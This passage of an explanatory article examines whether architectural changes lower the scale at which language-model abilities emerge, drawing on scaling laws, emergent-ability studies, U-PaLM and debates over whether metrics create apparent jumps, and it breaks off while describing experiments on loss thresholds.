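# Can better architectures lower the minimum scale at which AI capabilities appear?

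## What a minimum scale is and what could lower it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Since about 2018, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Some abilities, such as three-digit arithmetic, appeared only in the bigger models. This left open whether those abilities require a certain size or whether a smaller model with a different design could have them too. The question matters because the scale of training determines who can afford to build a model with a given ability.

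### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

"Scale" here covers a model's parameters, training tokens and training compute together. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that make up the training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the correction afterwards takes twice as many operations. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this rule took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

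Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. A model with a loss of 1.7 predicts about as well as if it were guessing among five or six equally likely tokens.

A network's architecture consists of its layers, how they connect, and how they pass information between tokens. Transformers, the dominant design, pass information through attention, which lets each token draw directly on any earlier one. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that a standard attention layer stores 512 mebibytes at 32,000 tokens, while the recurrent layer they chose stores about 1 mebibyte regardless of the text's length. Their model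 is a hybrid, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

Models also use computation after training. A model can write out intermediate steps before its answer, a practice called chain of thought. Each token it writes requires another pass through the network, so writing these steps adds computation without adding parameters.

### Three claims that share a name

The minimum scale for an ability can mean an observed threshold, which is the smallest scale at which a given family of models has performed a task clearly above chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold for one arithmetic test at 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Both families are transformers and took the same test, so neither number can be a property of arithmetic itself. Wei and colleagues call the scale "not an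 immutable property of the ability". These thresholds are also imprecise, because each family has only a few models and the threshold has to be the size of one of them.

A floor is a much stronger claim because it is the smallest scale at which any design could have the ability, including designs nobody has built. One small model that performs the task proves that the floor is no higher than that model's size, but failures by other small models, however many, prove nothing about it. Showing that a floor exists requires an argument about the task, and Wei and colleagues sketch two. Answering factual questions without looking anything up may require enough parameters to hold the facts in compressed form, and the more sequential steps a problem has, the more layers a network may need to solve it. The first requirement looks harder to avoid by redesigning the model, since the facts have to be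 stored somewhere. The second applies only to a model that must answer in one pass and uses each layer once.

An architectural limit means that, under stated assumptions, no model of a given architecture can perform a task, whatever its size. The standard example is state tracking, working out where things stand after a sequence of changes, such as cups being swapped. Merrill and colleagues summarize proofs that transformers cannot do this reliably as the sequence grows, while suitable recurrent networks can. Recurrent networks have trouble with recall, retrieving a particular item from earlier in the input, because their memory has a fixed size. Such proofs usually assume that an unproven conjecture from complexity theory is true and that the model answers without writing out intermediate steps. Where these proofs hold, switching to a suitable architecture removes the limit, while adding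 parameters does not.

When every model tested so far fails at a task, the cause could be a limit that holds at any scale or a threshold above the scales tested. Only a proof or a larger model that succeeds can show which it is.

### The smallest model that can reach a given loss

Scaling laws give the idea of a minimum a quantitative form. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers and fitted their losses with the formula

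L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor could not remove. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from finite model size, because even the best possible transformer with N parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training, because a real model sees a limited sample and takes a limited number of learning steps. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

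Suppose now that a capability appears once the loss falls to some value L*. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, which leaves A/N^α = L* − E, and solving for N gives the smallest sufficient size:

N_min = (A/(L* − E))^(1/α)

A model of exactly this size would need infinite data. Any larger model can reach L* with a finite number of tokens, namely

D = (B/(L* − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

If L* is at or below E, no finite scale of that architecture is enough, because both penalties are positive for every finite N and D, which keeps the loss above E. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a slightly different formula. It recommends redefining a task that requires a loss below the floor so that the model no longer has to handle the unpredictable part.

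As an invented example, suppose α = β = 0.25, E = 1.6, A = B = 100 and L* = 2.1. The gap between L* and E is 0.5, so N_min = (100/0.5)⁴ = 200⁴, or 1.6 billion parameters. A model twice that size, with 3.2 billion parameters, reaches L* with about 2.5 trillion tokens. The exponent 1/α, which is 4 here, magnifies small improvements, so cutting A by 10% reduces N_min by about 34% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656).

| Invented case | N_min | Tokens needed at 3.2 billion parameters | Least training compute for L* |
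|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.6 billion | 2.5 trillion | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| A lower by 10% | 1.05 billion | 0.46 trillion | 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| B lower by 10% | 1.6 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| E lower by 0.1 | 0.77 billion | 0.1 trillion | 0.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The last column shows that the smallest model that can reach L* is not the one that needs the least compute. With the starting values, the model that needs the least compute has 25.6 billion parameters, sixteen times N_min, and is trained on 25.6 billion tokens. The 3.2-billion-parameter model needs twelve times as much compute. In *Go smol or go home*, de Vries (2023) calculated this trade-off between model size and compute for the Chinchilla constants. Halving the size of the compute-optimal model takes 20% more compute, reducing it to 30% takes about 100% more, and reducing it to 25% takes 188% more. He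 calls the region around 30% the critical model size, below which further shrinking becomes close to impossible in practice, although the formula's own limit is lower.

An architecture can change any of the five constants, and its effect on the minimum scale depends on which ones it changes. Merrill and colleagues fitted the same law to transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids trained on identical data. With both exponents held at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference well outside the statistical error. The differences in A (70.1 against 71.8) and E were within it. At that exponent, a 12% lower B means about 43% fewer tokens for the same data penalty. Their remark that cutting A or B k-fold cuts the resources needed k-fold is true only for an exponent of 1. The hybrid therefore saves data, and hence compute, but the results don't show a clear reduction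 in N_min, which does not depend on B. When they let the exponents vary, the transformer needed fewer parameters than the hybrid at large token budgets.

All of this assumes that loss alone determines capability, so two models with equal loss can do the same things. De Vries already doubted this for small models trained unusually long, and experiments from 2023 onward tested it.

### How far to trust the constants

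Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published figure and refitted the law. They traced the poor fit of the original constants partly to rounding and partly to an optimizer that had stopped too early. Their estimate of E is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.69 in the original. For a target loss of 2.0, the original constants give an N_min of 1.6 billion parameters, and the corrected ones give 6.9 billion. For a target of 1.75, the original constants give about 230 billion parameters, but the target is below the corrected E, so no transformer of any size could reach it under the corrected law.

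The problem remains even with better fitting. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to far larger scales, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same target loss.

The law is more reliable for other uses. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that its recommended balance of parameters and tokens holds up despite sizable errors in the parameter counts. Merrill and colleagues, fitting only models of up to about 1 billion parameters, predicted the loss of two 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3% and of a 32-billion-parameter model to within 1.7%. Accurate loss predictions can still give inaccurate minimum sizes, because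 a small error in loss becomes a large error in size when the target loss is close to E. For example, if the target is 0.1 above E and the exponent is 0.25, an error of 0.02 in E can change N_min by a factor of 2.4. The formula is a good guide to which changes would help, but it can't reliably give exact minimum sizes.

Showing that a target loss is below E is much weaker evidence of impossibility than a proof about the architecture, because the meaning of E is disputed. If E is the entropy of text, it should be the same for every architecture. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026), which compares designs for models that handle images and text, uses a common E for this reason but calls that an assumption. It also cautions that separately fitted values can absorb differences at finite scale without revealing different true limits. Entropy also depends on how much preceding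 text the predictor may use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes the limiting loss to be the entropy given the available context, and hypothesizes that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law as that context lengthens. A design that uses more context could therefore legitimately lower E. The fitted value can also depend on the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gives a substantial E, while a rival formula, Farseer, gives one near zero.

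### Compute-equivalent gain, and what else moves a threshold

To compare different kinds of improvements, researchers convert them into training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) does this with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers apply an improvement to a model trained with compute C, measure its performance, and estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement helps as much as five times the training compute would on that test, though it may help far less on another.

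The gain can also vary with scale. In the invented example, a 10% cut in A or B gives a gain of about 1.5 at any target loss, but a better exponent gives a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. They measured the gain of transformers over LSTMs, an older, recurrent kind of network, as 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. If the old design cannot reach the target performance at all, C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined.

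Many things besides architecture produce such gains. Davidson and colleagues collected these from published results:

| What changed | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | Unchanged |
| Data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 | Unchanged |
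| Training method | Further training on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | Unchanged |
| Computation at answering time | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Computation at answering time | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Tools | Training to use a calculator, a search engine and the like | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |

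Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and place little confidence in any single figure, many of which are lower bounds. Even so, the gains they estimate are large enough to warrant caution about crediting architecture. If a 2026 model does with 7 billion parameters what once took 70 billion, the whole difference may come from its data and training, with an architecture that has barely changed. Multiplying separately measured gains also doesn't show how much each change contributed. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements whose individual gains multiply to 21.7 delivered only 7.9 when combined.

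The scaling law alone cannot distinguish these causes. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes three ways in which learning can stall: the model runs out of capacity, the fresh data runs out, or the training signal becomes so noisy that the model forgets as fast as it learns. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) helps with the noise, but its effect would appear in B and β in the fitted formula, as would the effects of cleaner data and a faster-learning architecture. To attribute a difference to the architecture, runs must hold data, optimizer and evaluation fixed, as Merrill and colleagues' small-scale runs did.

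Some effects do not fit even that separation. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that mixing attention with recurrent layers can reduce the number of intermediate steps a model has to write out. On tasks where this happens, the model needs less computation to produce an answer, a benefit that a parameter count would not capture.

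## 2017–2022: the first thresholds and the first that moved

The transformer dates from 2017. By 2020 a common view was that its size and the amount of training mattered far more than the details of its design. The main evidence came from experiments at OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on about 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell smoothly, by about 5% for each doubling of the parameters.

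### Shape and architecture

Kaplan and colleagues then kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the number of layers, their width and the number of attention operations each layer runs in parallel. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. Only models with a single layer or extreme proportions clearly departed from the trend.

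Making up a 3% difference in loss through size alone takes about 1.5 times as many parameters, because loss in their power law is proportional to N^−0.076 (1.03^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.5). That is small compared with the factor of a thousand or more between the smallest and largest models in some families. A bigger limitation is that the loss is an average over all text, so performance on a task that needs many layers could depend heavily on the model's shape without visibly affecting the average.

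Kaplan and colleagues found a clearer effect when they changed the architecture itself rather than just a transformer's shape. They trained LSTMs on the same text, in the same 1,024-token passages, and compared them with transformers that had the same number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the transformers but the later ones less well, which is consistent with a recurrent network's fixed-size memory. Gundlach and colleagues later measured the gap between the two architectures in training compute.

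In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to ten architectures, most of them variants of the transformer. They trained over 100 models, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of steps, then trained each one further on standard tests of language understanding. The architecture affected how fast models improved with scale as well as how good they were at a given size. The plain transformer improved fastest with compute, but other designs beat it at particular scales, so a comparison at one size can favor the wrong design for another. On the SuperGLUE tests, the Evolved Transformer, a design found by an automated search, scored slightly higher than the plain transformer at 60 to 80 million parameters (66.2 against 65.3) but clearly lower at 2 to 3 billion (78.3 against 81.5).

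Some of the differences were very large:

| Design | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 16 million | 2.47 | 56.9 |
| Plain transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer (shortens the text as it passes through the layers) | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer (reads the input without attention) | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 58.9 |
| Performer (uses a cheaper approximation of attention) | 739 million | 2.16 | 52.4 |

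The Performer did worse with 739 million parameters than the plain transformer did with 16 million. A poor choice of architecture can raise the size needed for a given score more than 46-fold. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Three of the models in the table have a loss of 1.61, yet their SuperGLUE scores range from 58.9 to 78.3. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE tasks generally require relating parts of the input to each other in a way that designs without attention handle badly.

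The researchers used a single training recipe, close to the one for Google's T5 transformer, which may have put the other designs at a disadvantage. Even so, they advised caution about expensive training runs with designs that drastically change attention, and thought this risk might explain why the largest language models stayed so close to the plain transformer. As a result, the thresholds reported by 2022 came almost entirely from one architecture.

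### The 2022 catalogue of thresholds

Wei and colleagues collected these thresholds in 2022. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Most of their cases use few-shot prompting, where the input includes a few solved examples and the model's parameters do not change. In that setting, an ability is emergent if scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance.

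For each task they drew a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. Every point was a separately trained model, and the models of one family formed a curve. They drew the same graphs with parameters on the horizontal axis, and the curves looked similar because most families had increased parameters and compute together. They made no such graphs for the amount of training data, since many families used the same number of tokens at every size. They also listed the smallest model that had shown each ability. A selection from that list:

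| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after further training to write out the steps | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million | LaMDA |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
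| Benefiting from chain of thought on mathematical word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | LaMDA |
| Following instructions, after further training | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | FLAN |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | PaLM |

A model can score above chance long before it becomes reliable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version got 3-digit sums right less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter version got 80% of the additions and 94% of the subtractions right. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. A 50% accuracy cutoff would put the threshold for 3-digit arithmetic at 175 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In 2023, researchers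 disputed whether the jumps themselves come from the way answers are scored.

The arithmetic entries also show that a threshold depends heavily on how models are trained and prompted. With few-shot prompting, 4- and 5-digit sums required 175 billion parameters. Models further trained to write out intermediate steps began to benefit from doing so on 8-digit sums at 40 million parameters, less than 1/4,000 as many. All of these models are transformers, so the difference comes from the extra training and the written steps.

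Gaps in size between the available models make some of these thresholds very uncertain. On MMLU, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher and 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla both did much better than guessing. They used nearly equal training compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the training tokens. The next smaller model in both families had only 7 billion parameters, so each family's real threshold could lie anywhere between that size and the size of the larger model. The required size therefore may not have fallen fourfold.

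### Why GPT-3 and LaMDA differed on arithmetic

On the arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP. A 29-billion-parameter version of LaMDA used the same compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 but still scored near zero.

LaMDA and GPT-3 are both decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and let each token draw only on earlier ones. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA was trained on 132 billion tokens, while every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with its original constants, predicts a loss of 2.12 for that LaMDA and 2.13 for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, neither of which could do the arithmetic. It predicts 2.09 for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 2.03 for the larger LaMDA, both of which could. These losses are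 approximate because the law comes from models trained on other text, but all four results are consistent with one loss threshold between 2.09 and 2.12 for both families. The fivefold difference in compute may therefore reflect how Google divided its compute between parameters and tokens, along with the wide gaps in scale between the LaMDA models, and may have little to do with architecture.

### Abilities that moved to smaller models

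Wei and colleagues expected thresholds to fall as researchers found better architectures, data and training procedures, and they gave examples where this had already happened. The largest group of examples comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. On 14 of them, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion. These 14 tests include spotting anachronisms, solving logic grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian.

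The 62-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed GPT-3 with about a third of the parameters. It used nearly as much compute (2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10²³) because it trained on 780 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. Longer training could explain much of that result, but not why PaLM also beat LaMDA, which had 137 billion parameters, more than twice as many as PaLM, and used 674 billion training tokens and nearly twice the compute.

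Something else must have helped. PaLM's training text contained more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's. Wei and colleagues also mention architectural differences, but their only example is that PaLM splits numbers into single digits, which changes how text becomes tokens and can leave the network's layers unchanged. Nobody had tested the differences one at a time, which Wei and colleagues say would have cost too much. The case shows that a model with fewer parameters and less compute can gain abilities that larger ones lack, but it gives little reason to credit the architecture.

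Instruction following offers a better case for architecture, because the smaller model that succeeded had a different one. In an experiment called FLAN, Google researchers trained decoder-only models further on many tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on new kinds of tasks. The extra training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only from 68 billion upward. Soon afterwards, another group, led by Victor Sanh, got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a two-part transformer called an encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the whole input, with each token able to draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the decoder writes the answer.

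Wei and colleagues note that encoder-decoders typically do better than decoder-only models after further training, which makes the architecture a plausible cause. But T5 had also been pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, whereas the FLAN models had been pretrained to predict the next token. The pretraining text differed too, and each group assembled its own collection of instructions. Separating these causes would have required training both architectures with the same pretraining task and the same instructions.

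Wei and colleagues also cite InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences. People rated the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version above those of much larger models across a broad range of uses. The ratings measured answer quality, so they do not show that the small model had gained every ability of the large ones.

### A changed objective on the same data

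Of these cases, UL2R, a short second phase of training, comes closest to a controlled experiment. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied it to PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using the same mixture of data as the original training, and called the results U-PaLM. For the largest model, the second phase used about 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16% to the training compute.

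The models spent half of this phase continuing a text from a given beginning and the other half filling in missing stretches, some only a few tokens long and others much longer. Tay and colleagues also changed the attention pattern so that each input token could draw on later input tokens, as in an encoder, but kept the number of parameters the same.

A 540-billion-parameter U-PaLM matched the final PaLM model on 26 standard language tests using about 2.35 times less training compute. Tay and colleagues also chose 21 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM had stayed roughly flat up to 62 billion parameters or still scored poorly at 540 billion. At 540 billion parameters, U-PaLM did better than PaLM on 19 of them, although the average score rose only from 64.3 to 67.7. On some tasks, such as checking a claim against a piece of evidence, U-PaLM's scores rose sharply at 62 billion parameters instead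 of the 540 billion PaLM had needed.

The most striking results came from tasks involving space. In one of them, "navigate", the model reads a series of turns and steps and must decide whether the walker ends up at the starting point. The 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on this task. Tay and colleagues suggest that attention in both directions helps because the model can relate each instruction to the ones that follow. But the large PaLM scored only 55.3% on a question with two possible answers, so the result is less impressive than the difference in size suggests. The choice of tasks also favored U-PaLM, because when researchers select tasks that one set of models did badly on, another set will tend to look better partly by luck.

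New data and a larger model can't explain the UL2R result, and the extra compute was tiny. But the result doesn't show how much the architecture contributed, because the attention pattern and the training objective changed together. Tay and colleagues credit both changes. Testing each one alone would have helped to separate their effects.

### Word in Context, where the larger model passed

The history of the Word in Context test shows how easily researchers can mistake a threshold for a limit of the architecture. The model reads two sentences that share a word and must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, but GPT-3 scored only 49.4% on the official test set. BERT-Large, a far smaller transformer with attention in both directions, scored 69.6%, although it had trained on examples of the task.

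Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak on several tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that its design might be the cause. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it cannot revise its reading of the first text in light of the second. It had also never been trained to fill in missing text, which had helped other models after further training. The researchers proposed building a model of GPT-3's size with attention in both directions. Their hypothesis was reasonable because it explained failures on several tasks at once, and smaller models had done better on them.

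The failures continued for a while. Chinchilla did no better than chance with one solved example, despite using more compute than GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 51.3% with one example and 58.5% with several for a 530-billion-parameter model. The 58.5% score was encouraging but uncertain, because GPT-3's score of about 55% with several examples on a different set of questions had not held up on the official test.

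Then PaLM passed with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. It was still a decoder-only transformer that predicted the next token, but it differed from GPT-3 in its data and other details, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The comparison within the PaLM family is more informative because the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions shared a design and a training mixture. Wei and colleagues found a large jump in the score between them.

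Tay and colleagues also tested the largest PaLM at earlier stages of its training, before and after UL2R. Their Word in Context scores show how the ability developed:

| Tokens seen in training | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | PaLM | U-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| 329 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 53.8% | 58.0% |
| 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 59.1% | 62.2% |

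After training on 182 billion tokens, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had used about as much compute as Chinchilla and, like Chinchilla, performed at chance level. The ability appeared only with further training, which suggests that parameter count alone is a poor measure of where this threshold lay.

U-PaLM has both features that Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might need: attention in both directions and training to fill in missing text. It scored higher than PaLM at every stage, and after 329 billion tokens it nearly matched what PaLM reached with 2.4 times as much training. Differences of a few points on a single test are weak evidence, but they suggest that Brown and colleagues were right that the redesign would help. The redesign was not necessary, however. Nobody had proved that a left-to-right transformer couldn't do the task, and GPT-3 had been below the threshold. After 182 billion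 tokens, the redesign was also not enough to lift the score far above chance.

### Abilities that might never emerge

Wei and colleagues also listed some 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model had yet done better than chance, and called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. The tasks include finding a checkmate in one move, solving sudoku puzzles and keeping track of objects as people swap them. "Navigate" was also on the list, and the largest U-PaLM scored 67% on that task.

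"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" cautions that scaling might not make models good at every task. Hardware limits might stop models from growing before some abilities appear, and an ability might emerge but level off before it becomes useful. Other abilities "may never emerge", such as those needed for tasks so unlike even a very large training dataset that models might never do them well. Because this last limit comes from the data, a larger model trained on similar text would not necessarily overcome it. A different architecture might, but only if it generalized further from the same data.

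## 2023–2025: thresholds in size, loss, metric or chance

By 2023 researchers had reported many thresholds in parameters and compute, and they began to disagree about what a threshold is. It could be the size at which a model gains an ability, or only the point at which gradual improvement becomes visible in the chosen metric. Later experiments tied some thresholds to a particular pretraining loss, and others partly to chance in individual training runs. Saying that a new architecture "lowered the threshold" means something different in each case.

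### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps in Wei and colleagues' graphs come from the researchers' choice of metric, and that the models improve gradually. Many tests use exact match, which gives full credit for a completely correct answer and none for any other.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^10, which is 0.1% for p = 0.5 and 35% for p = 0.9. If ℓ is the model's loss on each answer token, then p = e^(−ℓ), and the whole answer is right with probability e^(−10ℓ). In the invented example below, ℓ halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

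| Parameters | Each token right | Tokens right out of 10 | Five-token answer right | Ten-token answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 5.0 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 71% | 7.1 | 18% | 3.1% |
| 10 billion | 84% | 8.4 | 42% | 18% |
| 100 billion | 92% | 9.2 | 65% | 42% |
| 1 trillion | 96% | 9.6 | 81% | 65% |

On a test of 200 questions, the smallest model would probably get no ten-token answers right, and the ability would seem to appear somewhere above 1 billion parameters. The number of correct tokens shows no such threshold. Shortening the answers also lowers the apparent threshold without any change to the models, because each model scores as well on five-token answers as a model ten times as large does on ten-token answers.

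Token errors are not independent in practice, since one mistake in carrying can make several digits of a sum wrong, but the argument still holds as long as the score compounds small errors. Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored addition problems with metrics that give partial credit. Quanta Magazine reports that, under this scoring, the models predicted digits steadily more accurately as parameters increased.

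The same arithmetic applies to a new architecture. In the invented case, an architecture that cuts ℓ by 10% at every size helps as much as making the model 1.4 times larger, so the size needed for any given score falls by about 30%. This is a real drop in the threshold, but it doesn't come from any special benefit for long answers.

The harsh score may still be the right one for a user, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may find a smooth metric only after seeing the jump. A smooth curve found in hindsight helps explain a threshold, but it could not have been used to predict it.

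### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Compounding errors cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Accuracy can still hide gradual progress there, because the model gets no credit on a question until it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If this scoring alone explains the jumps, the probability of the right option should rise well before accuracy does.

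Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, checked this on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. During training, the probability that each model gave to the correct option stayed at the level of guessing, then began to rise at the same point as accuracy.

Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which Schaeffer and his colleagues had recommended. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always gives 25% to each scores 0.75, while one that always gives 100% to option A scores 1.5 on average. A model could therefore move from 1.5 to 0.75, which would look like steady improvement, without learning anything about the questions. For this reason, Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as progress,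 and by that standard the threshold remained. They think the same problem affects four BIG-Bench tests that Schaeffer and his colleagues had presented as smooth. By their reading of the graphs, only the largest model beat guessing on those tests.

The probability a model assigns to the correct answer's text can mislead in a similar way if researchers don't compare it with the probabilities of the wrong options. It can rise smoothly because the model is getting better at the language of exam answers in general. The wrong options then become more probable too, and the model is no better at telling the correct answer from the wrong ones.

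These results rule out the claim that scoring explains every jump, though it clearly explains some. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) applied one continuous measure to several tests. The jump disappeared for questions in Persian but remained for MMLU and arithmetic. A comparison of designs therefore needs both kinds of score. If the new design leads by a constant margin on the continuous score, it has made the model more efficient in general. An earlier break in the continuous curve would be better evidence that the design helps with the tested ability in particular.

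### Flat averages that hide movement

Wu and Lo also offer an explanation for the flat stretch before a jump. They collected 56 language models' answers to the 14,042 questions in MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their measure depends on the probability a model assigns to the correct option, divided by the total probability it assigns to all the options.

On the easiest questions, performance rose with training compute, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest questions, it fell and then rose. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out, so average performance stayed flat. The average started increasing sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began to rise again.

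One of the hard questions is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave it an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the word "doesn't" were removed from the question. On such questions, a model that has learned some of the subject but overlooks the negation scores worse than one that guesses.

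Wu and Lo used the pattern for forecasting by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, and averaging the two. On three tests, this predicted the later rise better than a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy. The forecasts are less impressive than they sound, because Wu and Lo located each jump by eye and chose the shapes of the curves based on the pattern they had seen. They also measured difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, so the "hard" group was bound to contain the questions that misled small models. The 56 models differ in data and training as well as architecture, so the curves can't isolate the effect of architecture.

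If the account is right, however, equal average scores are poor evidence that two designs are equally capable. A small model with a better architecture might already do well on easy questions but be misled more often by hard ones, leaving its overall score close to chance. Comparing the designs at each level of difficulty would reveal the difference.

### A threshold in loss

Du and colleagues mainly proposed measuring thresholds in pretraining loss instead of size. They trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and mixture of English and Chinese text.

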